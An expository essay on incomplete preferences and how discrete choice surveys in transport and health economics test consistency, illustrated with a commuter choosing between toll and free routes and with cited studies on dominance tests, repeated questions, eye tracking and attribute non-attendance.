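Suppose a toll road saves 20 minutes when traffic flows and no time when it jams. A driver who values an hour at exactly 12 euros would pay up to 4 euros for a trip without a jam. If she can say only that the chance of avoiding a jam is between 50 and 75 percent, the toll road is worth between 2 and 3 euros to her on average, and she can't rank it against the free road when the toll is 2.50 euros.

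Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call the two cases indecisiveness in tastes and indecisiveness in beliefs. A month of traffic records could narrow the driver's range of probabilities, but it would not help the traveller who doesn't know what an hour is worth to her. A person can also be indecisive in both ways, and then she prefers one option to another only if it is better under every combination of utility function and probability distribution she considers. Choice surveys usually state travel times as facts, so if respondents believe them, any remaining indecisiveness is mostly in tastes.

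### Telling a gap from a tie

A traveller who finds two routes equally good and one who can't rank them may both express no preference when asked to choose. The small-improvement test distinguishes them by making one route slightly better, for example by taking 10 cents off the price of a fast route that costs 3 euros extra. Someone who values an hour at exactly 12 euros was indifferent before and now prefers the fast route by 10 cents. For the traveller with a range of values, the fast route is now 90 cents worse under the lowest function and 1.10 euros better under the highest, so she still can't rank the two. The discount would have to exceed 1 euro for the fast route to be better under every function.

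The test assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if the two routes were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. It also assumes that the improvement is large enough to matter to the traveller. Someone who values an hour at exactly 12 euros but ignores differences of less than 1 euro would also ignore a 10-cent improvement. Doubling the time saved helps to distinguish this person from the traveller with unsettled tastes. The person with the threshold values saving 30 minutes at 6 euros and hesitates at extra prices from 5 to 7 euros, a range no wider than before. The traveller with unsettled tastes now hesitates from 4 to 8 euros. This comparison is inconclusive if thresholds also grow with the amounts at stake.

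Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that preferences inferred from choices can be incomplete. Many economists have held that they cannot, since every choice picks something. Eliaz and Ok look at which options a person ever picks from each of several menus, and treat the person as indifferent between two options only if both compare in the same way with every third option. The traveller always picks the discounted fast route over the full-price one, but sometimes picks the slow route over the discounted fast one, so the traveller is not indifferent between the full-price fast route and the slow route.

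If she sees all three routes at once, she may pick the discounted fast route or the slow one, but never the fast one at full price. An incomplete but orderly preference would produce this pattern, but the pattern violates the standard consistency condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. She sometimes picks the full-price route over the slow one, and sometimes picks the slow one from the menu of three, so the axiom implies that she should sometimes pick the full-price route from that menu too. Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom requires this only if she sometimes picks the full-price route over each of the routes she might pick from that menu, and she never picks it over the discounted one.

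This works in theory, but it depends on the difference between "sometimes" and "never", and a single careless answer turns "never" into "sometimes". The logit model does not help, because it gives every option some chance of being chosen. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, point out that any choice pattern with this property trivially passes their test for indifference. By that test, a commuter whose choices follow the logit model is indifferent between a 30-minute trip for 2 euros and a 45-minute trip for 5 euros. They stress that passing the test is necessary for indifference but not sufficient to establish it.

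Ok and Tserenjigmid also study random utility models whose random terms can take only a limited set of values. Suppose a traveller values an hour at exactly 12 euros and each route's random term lies between −0.50 and +0.50 euros. She always takes the fast route when it costs less than 2 euros extra, never takes it above 4, and may do either in between. They prove that an incomplete preference can explain which options she ever picks in a model of this kind. If the random terms are independent and have the same distribution, a complete preference combined with occasional experiments with worse options can explain them too. Under the first explanation, she has no ranking of the routes between 2 and 4 euros, while under the second she ranks every pair, valuing an hour at 12 euros. An analyst who wants to know what is good for her has to choose between the two explanations on other grounds.

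*Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that requiring preferences to satisfy Eliaz and Ok's condition rules out no additional patterns of choice if the only evidence is what people pick from which menus. The condition is therefore better understood as a sensible way to classify choices than as a hypothesis that those choices could refute. More detailed answers should help, and *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which people could choose several options at once.

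### What a survey makes of the traveller

The traveller with the range now takes an ordinary forced-choice survey. The researcher tests four extra prices for the fast route, spread evenly around 3 euros, and asks about each many times. The traveller chooses the route she prefers when she has a preference and tosses a coin when she doesn't. The last column shows the logit model that best fits her answers.

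| Extra price of the fast route | How often she picks it | Fitted logit model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.50 euros | 100% | 93% |
| 2.50 euros | 50% | 70% |
| 3.50 euros | 50% | 30% |
| 4.50 euros | 0% | 7% |

The fitted coefficients are about −1.74 per euro and −0.35 per minute, which imply a value of 12 euros an hour and fairly noisy choices. A person who firmly values an hour at 12 euros and makes mistakes of the kind the logit model assumes would produce the last column, so the analyst would report the same two coefficients for both people.

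In principle, the flat stretch in the middle of her answers would show that she cannot rank some of the pairs. But a respondent who answers about a dozen questions sees each of the four prices only about three times, which is too few to distinguish a 50 percent chance of choosing an option from a 70 percent chance. Pooling respondents makes the problem worse, because their flat stretches begin and end at different prices and average out to a smooth curve. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, models people who have incomplete preferences and try to complete them, and suggests that this could explain the choice probabilities in models of random choice.

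The estimate of 12 euros an hour also depends on the prices tested and on the traveller's use of a coin to settle her doubts, even though her preferences stay the same. If the researcher had tested 2.50, 3.50, 4.50 and 5.50 euros, the estimate would have been about 11.40 euros an hour. If all the prices had been between 2 and 4 euros, her answers would not have varied with price, and there would be no value to report. If she always took the faster route when in doubt, she would switch at 4 euros and appear to value an hour at 16 euros, and if she always took the cheaper one, the figure would be 8 euros.

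The survey report omits the width of the traveller's range. Karni and Vierø propose a measure of incompleteness that would preserve it, the gap between the highest and lowest sure amounts that a person can't rank against an option. They define it for gambles, but applied to the 15 minutes it would be 2 euros. The confidence interval around the 12 euros doesn't measure this width, because it shrinks as the researcher surveys more people, while the traveller's range stays as wide. The scale doesn't measure it either, because carelessness also lowers the scale.

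The loss matters when a government uses the number. Suppose all 10,000 users of the bypass valued earlier at 30,000 euros a day have this range. The bypass costs 27,000 euros a day, which they share equally, at 2.70 euros each. By the standard calculation, the government should build it, because the benefits exceed the costs by 3,000 euros a day. But 2.70 euros is inside every traveller's range, so no traveller has a preference between having the bypass at that price and going without it. The true range of benefits is 20,000 to 40,000 euros a day, and the travellers' preferences support neither decision, though the government may have other good reasons to build.

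### The case for completeness

People can choose between two options without ranking them, for instance by tossing a coin. This weakens the most practical defence of completeness, which is that people have to act. The traveller will take one road or the other, and a ministry will build the bypass or not. Aumann asked of such cases, "Is it rational to force decisions?" Even when circumstances force a decision, it doesn't show that the traveller or the ministry had ranked the options.

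A better version of this defence is that people who act without a ranking can lose money. Suppose the traveller holds a discounted pass for the fast route. Someone offers her a pass for the slow route in exchange, and she agrees because she can't rank the two. She also can't rank the slow pass against a full-price fast one, so she then swaps the slow pass for that. She is back on the fast route but 10 cents worse off, and someone could repeat the swaps.

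Bewley answers by assuming *inertia*, meaning that a person keeps what she has, the *status quo*, unless she prefers the alternative. The traveller then refuses the first swap, so the trick never starts. I find this a convincing reply to the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to exploitation, but Bewley admits that rationality permits inertia without requiring it. He also limits its protection to choices that people will carry out, and writes that choices between hypothetical choices could be "highly intransitive". A forced-choice survey uses imaginary routes and has no status quo, so it falls well outside that protection.

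A more theoretical defence is that choice defines preference, so anyone who takes the fast route prefers it by definition. Bewley objects that on this definition people always do what they want, even under threats of violence. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that the defence is circular, because a choice between two options directly reveals a preference only if we already assume that preferences are complete.

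Bewley concedes that incomparability is an "empty category" for anyone who accepts the definition. Someone who has chosen one route either will or won't accept a small bribe to switch, and the definition counts either response as a preference or an indifference. But the traveller with the range might decide by coin flip on two different days. On Monday she gets the fast route and refuses 10 cents to switch, and on Tuesday she gets the slow route and again refuses 10 cents. The definition implies that her preference reversed overnight, though only the result of the coin flip changed. A defender can reply that preferences fluctuate. Cailloux and Destercke answer that people's choices also shift in predictable directions when only the presentation changes, which random fluctuation doesn't explain. This counts against a stable ranking, but a person could still have a complete ranking that changes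 with the presentation.

Even if we define preferences by people's choices, a utility function may not fit them. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. Only 20 of them made choices that a well-behaved utility function fits perfectly, though more than two thirds missed a perfect fit by no more than 10 percent of their budget. Utility maximisation is therefore a useful approximation for many people, but it is not true by definition.

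The remaining defence of completeness is that models that allow incomplete preferences predict less, and its critics have to concede part of this. Bewley accepts that in his theory one can't predict decisions from preferences alone. For an extra price of 2.50 euros, we can infer from the range only that the traveller might take either road, while the fitted logit model gives a figure of 70 percent, which a planner will want when deciding how many lanes to build.

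But the logit model gets to 70 percent only by adding a distribution of random terms to a complete ranking. The ranking alone, at 12 euros an hour, implies that she takes the fast route every time at 2.50 euros. Adding a coin toss to the incomplete model gives an equally definite 50 percent. Both models need an extra assumption about what happens when the options are close, and neither assumption follows from the preferences.

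Incomplete preferences with inertia also predict a gap between buying and selling prices, which the standard model in its usual form does not. The traveller will pay at most 2 euros to switch from the slow route to the fast one, but if she starts on the fast route, she will want at least 4 euros to give it up. *Incomplete Preferences, Stochastic Choice, And Time And Risk Preferences*, a research summary from ISERP at Columbia University, notes that buying prices are often lower than selling prices and proposes to test whether incomplete preferences can account for this. People who dislike losses more than they like equal gains would show the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't prove that preferences are incomplete.

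The objection about weak predictions mostly does not apply when people are free not to choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes a model in which a person picks an option if she prefers it to all the others and otherwise puts the decision off. The model predicts that the choices she does make will be fully consistent, so a single reversal would refute it.

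## Tests of consistency inside choice surveys

People who answer an ordinary choice survey can't put off a decision, so a researcher who doubts that they have a ranking has to look for inconsistencies in their choices, usually by adding a few test questions. In health economics, Hougaard and colleagues describe the concern that a patient with no real view about two unfamiliar treatments may name one anyway to avoid disappointing the person asking. Four kinds of test question are common, and the commuter's routes can illustrate them.

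- A *dominance test* offers one option that is at least as good as the other on every attribute and better on at least one. A commuter who picks a 45-minute trip for 4 euros over a 30-minute trip for 4 euros fails it.
- A *repeat* is the same question asked again later in the questionnaire. She fails if she changes her answer.
- A *transitivity test* asks about all three pairs that three routes can form. She fails if her answers run in a circle.
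- A *contraction or expansion test* takes options out of a question or adds some. If she picks route A from three routes, she should still pick it when one of the other two is gone.

The random utility model predicts some failures on all four tests, so a count of failures means little until we compare it with the number the model predicts.

### Choices with an obvious answer

Ryan and Bate (2001), in *Testing the assumptions of rationality, continuity and symmetry*, surveyed users of a rheumatology clinic in the Grampian area of Scotland about a clinic run by a specialist nurse. The survey included two tests of "rationality", which in this literature usually means dominance tests. Over 30 percent of respondents gave at least one "irrational" answer.

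If failures on the two questions were independent, about 16 percent of respondents failed each one. The logit model predicted that 18 percent of commuters would choose the slower of two equally expensive trips. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since they come from different surveys, one of them imaginary, but the prediction shows that a failure rate of this size can be consistent with the model.

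A better comparison uses each survey's own coefficients. For *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for the details of their dominance tests and used the fitted logit models to predict how many respondents would pick the worse option. In seven of the 14 questions they analysed, significantly fewer people picked it than predicted. In five the difference was not significant, and in only two more people picked it than predicted. The highest failure rate in any of the surveys was 21 percent, but the researchers who ran that survey had wrongly treated one option as dominant.

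Respondents therefore tend to do better on obvious questions than the model predicts, probably because people make fewer mistakes when the answer is easy. This suggests a problem with the model's assumption of a constant scale more than with the respondents.

Tervonen and colleagues recognise a weakness in this comparison. A badly designed survey produces small coefficients, which imply that people choose almost at random even between a good option and a bad one. In one survey, whose coefficients were far from significant, the model predicted that 49 percent of respondents would fail, so almost any observed failure rate would look acceptable.

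Dominance tests also provide very little evidence about completeness. The traveller who values an hour at anything from 8 to 16 euros prefers the faster of two equally expensive routes at every value in her range. She will pass every dominance test, because none requires her to give up one thing for another. A high pass rate is good evidence that people read the question and understood whether more or less of each attribute is better.

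### The same question twice

Unlike a dominance test, a repeated question can require a trade-off, so it seems to be a better test of whether people have a ranking. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, Laba, Brien and Jan (2012) surveyed 161 Australian adults online. Respondents imagined taking two long-term medicines and chose which they would rather continue. Each medicine had eight attributes, including side effects, the risk of an early death, cost and the number of doses a day. Each respondent answered ten questions, including a dominance test and a repeat. Of the respondents, 91 percent passed the dominance test, but only 77 percent gave the same answer to the repeated question.

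Did the other 23 percent lack a preference? The model gives another explanation. If a respondent picks one medicine with probability 0.87 each time, independently, she picks it twice with probability 0.87² and picks the other one twice with probability 0.13². The chance that her answers agree is

0.87² + 0.13² = 0.757 + 0.017 = 0.77

So a sample in which everyone has a clear favourite and occasionally departs from it would produce the Australian result. For the commuter, a probability of 0.87 corresponds to an advantage of 3.80 euros. Her original routes differed by only 1 euro, and she chose A with probability 0.62, so the same formula gives a pass rate of 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random choice. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on which question the researcher repeats, and rates from different surveys aren't comparable unless the options were about equally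 far apart.

Laba and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.48. Kappa is the amount by which agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, given how popular each answer is, divided by the largest possible excess. With 77 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.48 implies a chance level of 56 percent, which is what we would see if one of the two medicines got about two thirds of the choices each time. The reported kappa rules out the simplest explanation, that everyone favours the same medicine with probability 0.87, because kappa would then be zero. But if 73 percent of respondents favour one medicine with probability 0.87 and the rest favour the other just as strongly, agreement is 77 percent and kappa is about 0.49, very close to the reported value.

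A different population would also fit these results. Suppose 54 percent of respondents always give the same answer and 46 percent toss a coin. Half of the coin tossers would repeat their answer by chance, so agreement is again 77 percent. Kappa is also about the same if about four fifths of the consistent respondents favour the same medicine. Yet nearly half of this population may have no preference, whereas everyone in the first population has one. Asking a third time would not distinguish the two populations, since about 66 percent of people in either would give three matching answers. If the question were asked four times, about 57 percent of the first population and 60 percent of the second would give the same answer every time, a gap too small to detect in a sample of 161.

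Even with many repeats, an even split could mean either a tie or an inability to compare. Hougaard and colleagues add that the usual way of reading repeated choices makes completeness impossible to test. If "prefers A to B" means "picks A at least half the time", then every pair has a ranking, because at least one of the two options must be picked at least half the time. A repeat measures how reliably a person answers. Laba and colleagues nevertheless call theirs a test of completeness, as others in the field had done before them.

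Ryan and San Miguel (2003) made the most ambitious attempt at such a test in *Revisiting the axiom of completeness in health care*. They compared choices about a supermarket, a dental consultation and bowel cancer screening, expecting people's preferences to be better formed for some than for others, presumably best for the supermarket. According to Hougaard and colleagues, respondents answered on a five-point scale from "strongly prefer a" to "strongly prefer b", with "indifferent" in the middle. Ryan and San Miguel asked one question twice, then a second question twice. They did not count a change from "strongly prefer" to "prefer" as a reversal.

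Ryan and San Miguel attribute each pattern of reversals to a different cause. The table compares their explanations with how two hypothetical respondents would choose if they had to pick either a or b. One picks her favourite with probability 0.87, and the other has no preference and picks each option with probability 0.5.

| Reversals | Ryan and San Miguel's reading | Respondent with a favourite | Coin tosser |
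| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither question | Complete preferences | 60% | 25% |
| First question only | Learning | 17.5% | 25% |
| Second question only | Random error or tiredness | 17.5% | 25% |
| Both questions | Incomplete preferences | 5% | 25% |

The scheme would classify the coin tosser as having incomplete preferences only a quarter of the time, and complete preferences equally often. It would also attribute learning to more than a sixth of respondents who had learned nothing. Hougaard and colleagues point out that one repeat isn't enough to distinguish between learning, error and a real change of mind. To detect learning, a researcher needs to use several repeats and check whether the answers stabilize. Even that may mislead, because someone who learns how complicated a decision is may start to waver over a question she first answered confidently.

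Ryan and San Miguel found too little evidence to support the expectation that preferences would be less complete for health care. Hougaard and colleagues note that, in most comparisons, imprecise preferences were more common for the supermarket. They attribute this to its vague descriptions, in which prices were only "high, medium or low". That seems plausible, and it illustrates the difficulty with the whole approach, because shoppers who know what they want from a supermarket may still be unable to choose between two that a questionnaire barely describes.

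### Answers that run in a circle

Transitivity is in a better position than completeness, because repeated choices can in principle refute it. But asking about each pair once is not enough. Take three routes, each worth 1 euro more to the commuter than the next. She picks the better of two neighbouring routes 62 percent of the time, and the best over the worst 73 percent of the time. The chance that her three answers form a circle is

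0.62 × 0.62 × 0.27 + 0.38 × 0.38 × 0.73 = 0.21

The systematic part of her utility ranks the routes consistently, but she still contradicts herself in about one in five cases. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair does so in one in four. Hougaard and colleagues criticise studies that fit a random utility model and then count every respondent with a circular answer as violating transitivity, since such studies seem to "disregard the stochastics". More people will contradict themselves at least once if they answer more questions or if the options are closer in utility.

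Their own test has two steps. The researcher takes three options, asks one person to choose between each pair many times, and uses a binomial test to check whether the choices for each pair differ significantly from an even split. If any pair fails this check, the data can't refute transitivity for those three options. If all three pairs pass, the researcher looks at which option the person chose more often in each pair. Of the eight possible combinations, two are circular, and only these count against transitivity.

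At the usual 5 percent level, a pair needs at least six identical answers to be decisive. Hougaard and colleagues also recommend a stricter level for each pair when several are tested at once, which raises the minimum to seven for three pairs. The commuter would have to answer 21 questions about the same three routes and choose the same route every time a pair was repeated, whereas a typical health survey asks about a dozen questions in all. Hougaard and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that most realistic data could reject transitivity for an individual, and they consider it reasonable to use models that assume it. This is a sensible working rule, but the reason for it is that a dozen answers reveal little about one person, and people could violate transitivity quite often without anyone noticing.

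### Options added and taken away

Contraction and expansion tests have the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to answer exactly the same question twice. The economist Amartya Sen formulated the two properties they test. Contraction requires that an option chosen from a large set also be chosen from any subset that still contains it. Expansion requires, roughly, that an option a person chooses from each of two sets also be her choice when the sets are combined. Louviere and Lancsar remark that such tests resemble a test of the weak axiom of revealed preference, the condition that the traveller with a range of values could violate without being confused.

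San Miguel, Ryan and Amaya-Amaya (2005), in *‘Irrational’ stated preferences*, built both tests into a choice experiment. Most respondents passed, but passing depended on how complex the task was and on who was answering. Neither should matter if the tests measure only whether people have a consistent ranking. The model predicts that complexity will matter if harder tasks make choices noisier. It also predicts a fair number of failures. If commuters' random terms are drawn afresh, 38 percent of those who pick route A from a set of three would pick B once the third route is removed.

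The researchers also looked into why people made inconsistent choices. The version of the study in Ryan, Gerard and Amaya-Amaya's *Using Discrete Choice Experiments to Value Health and Health Care* sorts these explanations into themes. A significant proportion of those who failed the tests seemed to have reformulated the experiment and answered a somewhat different question from the one on the page. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, later had respondents think aloud and found sensible reasons for some answers that failed the tests.

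In an example from Tervonen and colleagues, a patient assumes that a more expensive service provides better care, and so chooses an option that looks worse in every respect the researcher had in mind. Her choice reflects a preference rather than irrationality, but the analyst will wrongly record it as a preference for paying more.

### Deleting people who fail

Researchers have to decide what to do with respondents who fail a test. Of the 112 health studies from 2015 that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed, 49 percent included at least one test of choice behaviour and 25 percent (28 studies) included a dominance test. In 46 percent of those 28 studies, researchers excluded respondents for failing the dominance test, either alone or together with other tests. Researchers gave different reasons for using it, describing it as a check on understanding in eight of the 28 studies, a check on attention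 in four and a test of rationality in three.

Lancsar and Louviere (2006) make the best-known case against exclusion in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*. They argue that researchers often can't tell which answers are irrational, so deletion may remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power. They add that random utility theory may be able to accommodate irrational answers anyway. In their later paper, Louviere and Lancsar point out that a rational person need not want more of everything and may always put one attribute first. Deleting people who always put one attribute first can remove a large part of the sample. *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments* found that 45 percent of respondents to a survey about out-of-hours care from family doctors had a dominant preference for one attribute.

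Deleting respondents who fail a consistency test can bias the results, which is easiest to see when the test is a repeated question. Suppose a researcher asks commuters twice whether they would pay 3 euros to save 15 minutes and deletes everyone who changes their answer. Commuters who value an hour at 12 euros are indifferent between the two options, so half of them change their answer. Those who value it at 4 or 24 euros do so less often. Deletion therefore removes a larger share of commuters near the middle of the distribution, and those who remain look more divided about the value of time than commuters really are.

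A repeated question is also a poor filter for inattentive respondents. Suppose that 50 of 100 respondents choose by tossing a coin and the other 50 pick their favourite with probability 0.87. Deleting everyone who answers one repeated question differently the second time removes about 25 of the coin tossers and 11 of the others, so coin tossers still make up 39 percent of the remaining sample.

There is still a reasonable case for screening. People taking online surveys can click through without reading, and Tervonen and colleagues consider it vital to identify them because random answers make every estimate less certain. Random answers also pull predicted shares towards an even split, which can mislead a health service trying to predict how many people will come to a new clinic. A dominance test suits this purpose better than a repeated question, since people who read it seldom fail and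 people who don't fail half the time. However, those who fail may have more trouble with numbers or medical language than other people, so excluding them could mean the survey no longer represents the patients it is about.

Excluding "irrational" respondents can bias the estimates even if those respondents don't differ significantly from the others in their characteristics, since two patients of the same age and sex can want different things from a clinic. Ryan and Bate relied on such a comparison when they concluded that their exclusions would not bias the estimates. It is better to estimate the model with and without the people who failed. Ten of the 28 studies with a dominance test did this, and none of their models was sensitive to the exclusion. Laba and colleagues did it for both of their tests. Excluding those who failed the dominance test made no difference to the coefficients, and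 excluding those who failed the repeat test reduced statistical power without changing the relative sizes of the coefficients. They kept everyone in the final model, partly because of Lancsar and Louviere's warning.

These comparisons are reassuring about the estimates, but they don't show that the people who failed the tests had preferences, because removing people who answer every question at random would also leave the ratios between coefficients unchanged.

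Hougaard and colleagues see no reason to delete any data as long as the number of violations is within the range the model predicts. This seems right as a general rule. A researcher with other evidence that a respondent wasn't reading, such as an impossibly short completion time, has a good reason to drop that person, but that reason doesn't depend on the preference axioms.

### Best and worst answers

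Some surveys ask respondents to pick both the best and the worst of three or more options. With three options, the two answers give a complete ranking. Louviere and Lancsar recommend such questions for getting more data from each person, enough in some cases to estimate a model for a single respondent. Analysts then usually pool the two kinds of answer, which assumes that both come from the same preferences, so that the option picked as worst is the one the person ranks last.

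Health economists checked this by showing people with chronic pain descriptions of programmes that help patients manage it themselves. The programmes differed in cost and in four aspects of personal care, such as how well the information suited the patient. Each respondent saw 12 sets of three programmes. The researchers randomly assigned 156 people to name only the best programme in each set and 155 to name only the worst, and they adjusted for a difference in age between the groups.

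Respondents who picked the worst programme gave noisier answers than those who picked the best, whose scale was about 20 percent higher. A difference in scale alone would not affect willingness to pay, but the two groups also valued some aspects of the programmes differently. Personalised information was worth about £16 to those who picked the best programme and less than £9 to those who picked the worst, and willingness to pay also differed significantly for one of the other three aspects.

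Another 517 people, recruited four months earlier, answered both the "best" and "worst" questions about each set. Their "best" answers were less consistent than those of people asked only for the best option, and in the fitted model more of them appeared to ignore the cost. Deleting the "worst" answers therefore doesn't make such a survey equivalent to one that asks only for the best option. This comparison is weaker than the first because these people were not part of the random assignment and differed from the best-only group in age, sex and income.

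The difference in price is hard to explain if people have a single ranking and report it with more or less noise. They may have one complete ranking for choosing and another for rejecting. Or they may have a range of acceptable prices, like the traveller, and settle doubts in favour of better care when they look for the best programme and of saving money when they look for the worst. The pain experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it gives a health service no reason to use one price for personalised information instead of the other.

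## How respondents reach their answers

Consistency tests use only the answers people give, and a patient who weighs up six features of a treatment may tick the same boxes as one who reads only the first line. To find out how people choose, researchers have asked them to think aloud, tracked their eye movements and questioned them afterwards. Much of this work concerns *attribute non-attendance*, which means ignoring one or more of the attributes shown. This conflicts with the standard model, which assumes that people weigh every attribute against every other.

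### Thinking aloud

For *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment* (2016), Veldwijk, Determann and colleagues interviewed 70 Dutch people who had completed one of two health surveys at least six months earlier. Half were parents, nearly all women, whose survey was about vaccinating children against rotavirus. The other half were men, aged 68 on average, whose survey was about prostate cancer screening. Each survey had five attributes. Participants talked through four choices aloud, and the interviewers then asked them what they thought the attributes meant and how they had decided.

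Most participants could handle the numbers. For example, 89 percent of the men correctly worked out how many of 2,000 would receive unnecessary treatment if the rate was 200 in 1,000. They had more trouble with what the numbers referred to. The vaccine survey defined severe side effects as one condition, in which part of the bowel slides into the part next to it. About half the parents also had other side effects in mind, such as a high temperature or death. Some of the men thought an unnecessary biopsy was the same thing as an unnecessary treatment, or that a biopsy causes incontinence. A parent thinking of death will give up more to avoid a side effect than one thinking of the bowel condition, and the analyst will attribute the whole amount to the bowel condition.

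The parents mentioned three or more attributes 73 percent of the time when explaining their choices, and the men 60 percent of the time. Veldwijk and colleagues count this as evidence that people were trading one attribute against another, as continuity requires. That seems too generous, because a mother could mention a vaccine's price, years of protection and effectiveness but always choose the most effective one, without trading any attribute against another.

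The interviewers also recorded whether people weighed one attribute level against another, which is closer to what the model assumes. Among the explanations that mentioned at least three attributes, 86 percent of the parents' and 60 percent of the men's included such a trade-off. Multiplying these figures by the share of explanations that mentioned that many attributes gives spoken trade-offs in about 62 percent of choices about the vaccine and 36 percent of choices about screening. People may have made trade-offs in some of the other choices without mentioning them.

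Sixteen participants, 15 of them men from the screening survey, consistently used fewer than three attributes. Nine said that only those attributes mattered to them. The other seven found it hard to weigh more attributes or didn't understand some of them. A few participants said which option was better on each attribute but never chose between the options as a whole, and one asked, "Can I switch between scenarios within one question?" Veldwijk and colleagues take this as a sign that they had not understood the task. That may be right, but someone who knows which level of each attribute he prefers but has no ranking of the whole options would behave the same way. In an ordinary online survey he would have had to tick a box, and the researchers would not have known that he had no such ranking.

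These participants had volunteered for a second study and had an interviewer listening, so they probably took more care than most respondents. Participants with less education tended to mention fewer attributes and make fewer trade-offs, though the groups were too small for statistical tests.

### Where people look

Eye tracking records where respondents look, so it doesn't rely on their accounts of their own thinking. Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, tracked the eyes of 32 people, mostly staff at an Australian university, as they chose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither. Each question concerned joint pain or insomnia and showed three to eight attributes. Half the participants started with the simplest questions and half with the most complex, which helps to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of practice and tiredness.

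Spinks and Mortimer counted an attribute as seen if a participant's eyes rested on it at least once for either medicine. In the joint-pain question with three attributes, every participant saw all three. In the two questions with eight attributes, only about half the participants saw all eight.

Even this overstates how many people could have compared the medicines' prices. In the question with six attributes, 22 percent looked at neither price. Including them, 44 percent missed the conventional medicine's price and 34 percent missed the complementary medicine's, so 56 percent missed at least one and can hardly have compared the two. Participants may also skip entire options, which *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (2018) investigated in two eye-tracking experiments with 109 and 117 people.

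Eye tracking is better at ruling out a trade-off than at confirming one. Someone who never looked at a price almost certainly didn't weigh it, but someone who did look may have dismissed it at once. The recordings also show that people's viewing habits change during a survey. Only ten of the 32 participants looked at the same share of the attributes in every question, and because the number of attributes varied, these ten must have looked at everything. The other 22 skipped a larger share in some questions than in others, whereas most models of non-attendance assume that a person ignores the same attributes throughout.

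### Asking people afterwards

A cheaper method is to put *debriefing questions* at the end of the survey. Pearce, Mulhern and colleagues asked researchers who had published health discrete choice experiments whether they did this (*How are debriefing questions used in health discrete choice experiments?*, 2017). Half of the 70 who replied had done so. Of those, 91 percent asked about difficulty, 49 percent about understanding and 31 percent about ignored attributes. Many had not analysed the answers.

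The debriefing questions about difficulty were often vague. Some asked how difficult it was to choose, and others asked about understanding the task, telling the options apart or imagining the situation. A respondent who reports difficulty may have come across an unfamiliar word, two options that were nearly equal, or two options she couldn't rank. Separating these cases would provide valuable evidence about completeness, but Pearce and colleagues could not tell which debriefing questions were meant to assess completeness.

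### Stated and inferred non-attendance

The *stated* measure of non-attendance, one of the two usual measures, comes from debriefing questions in which respondents report which attributes they ignored. They answer either once for the whole series of choices or after each choice. Van Loo, Scarpa and colleagues compared the two methods in a survey about poultry meat with sustainability labels.

For the *inferred* measure, the analyst estimates from the choices themselves how many people ignored each attribute. The usual tool is a latent class model in which each class ignores a different set of attributes. For the commuter's two attributes there are four classes. With coefficients of −0.10 per minute and −0.50 per euro, these are their chances of choosing route A, which saves 15 minutes and costs 2 euros more:

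| Class | Chance of choosing route A |
| --- | --- |
| Weighs time and price | 62% |
| Ignores price | 82% |
| Ignores time | 27% |
| Ignores both | 50% |

Each class of respondents ignores a different combination of attributes, or none. The coefficients are the same in every class, except that an ignored attribute has a coefficient of zero. Five attributes give 32 classes, so analysts usually drop the ones that turn out to be nearly empty.

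Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the EQ-5D-5L in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* The EQ-5D-5L is the most widely used questionnaire for describing health-related quality of life, and covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each at five levels. The researchers analysed the answers of 1,432 Australians, who each made 21 choices between two states of health. They compared four ways of constructing the questions, each in two versions. In one version, all five attributes could differ between the two states. The other version had *overlap*, meaning that two attributes had the same level in both states. The researchers randomly assigned the version each person received.

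| Method of construction | Attended to all five, no overlap | Attended to all five, overlap | Ignored all five, no overlap | Ignored all five, overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator-developed | 28.4% | 30.8% | 15.0% | 21.5% |
| Ngene software | 24.6% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 22.9% |
| SAS software | 22.3% | 49.4% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Bayesian efficient design | 22.6% | 28.2% | 17.8% | 14.1% |

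In two of the four designs, overlap roughly doubled the share of respondents who attended to all five attributes. But overlap also makes the task easier by removing some of the trade-offs, so the increase doesn't mean that people were weighing five attributes at once. In three of the four designs, overlap also increased the estimated share of people who ignored every attribute.

Respondents often ignore some of the attributes they are shown, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which, on average, 47 percent of respondents attended to every attribute and 30 percent ignored the cost. The share attending to every attribute ranged from 6 to 100 percent. Hindsley and colleagues also examined 70 choice experiments published in six environmental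 economics journals between 2021 and 2025, and found only two that made non-attendance a main part of the analysis.

### Why the two measures disagree

In the Australian survey, respondents whom the model classified as ignoring everything spent a median of 3.2 minutes on the 21 choices, or about nine seconds on each. Those classified as attending to everything took 6.3 minutes, so the classes reflect a real difference in effort. Yet among those classified as ignoring everything who answered the debriefing question, 56 percent agreed that they had considered the entire description.

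Some respondents may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Others may have honestly said they considered an attribute because they read it, even though it didn't affect their choice. People who skip an attribute only occasionally also can't accurately answer a question about the whole survey.

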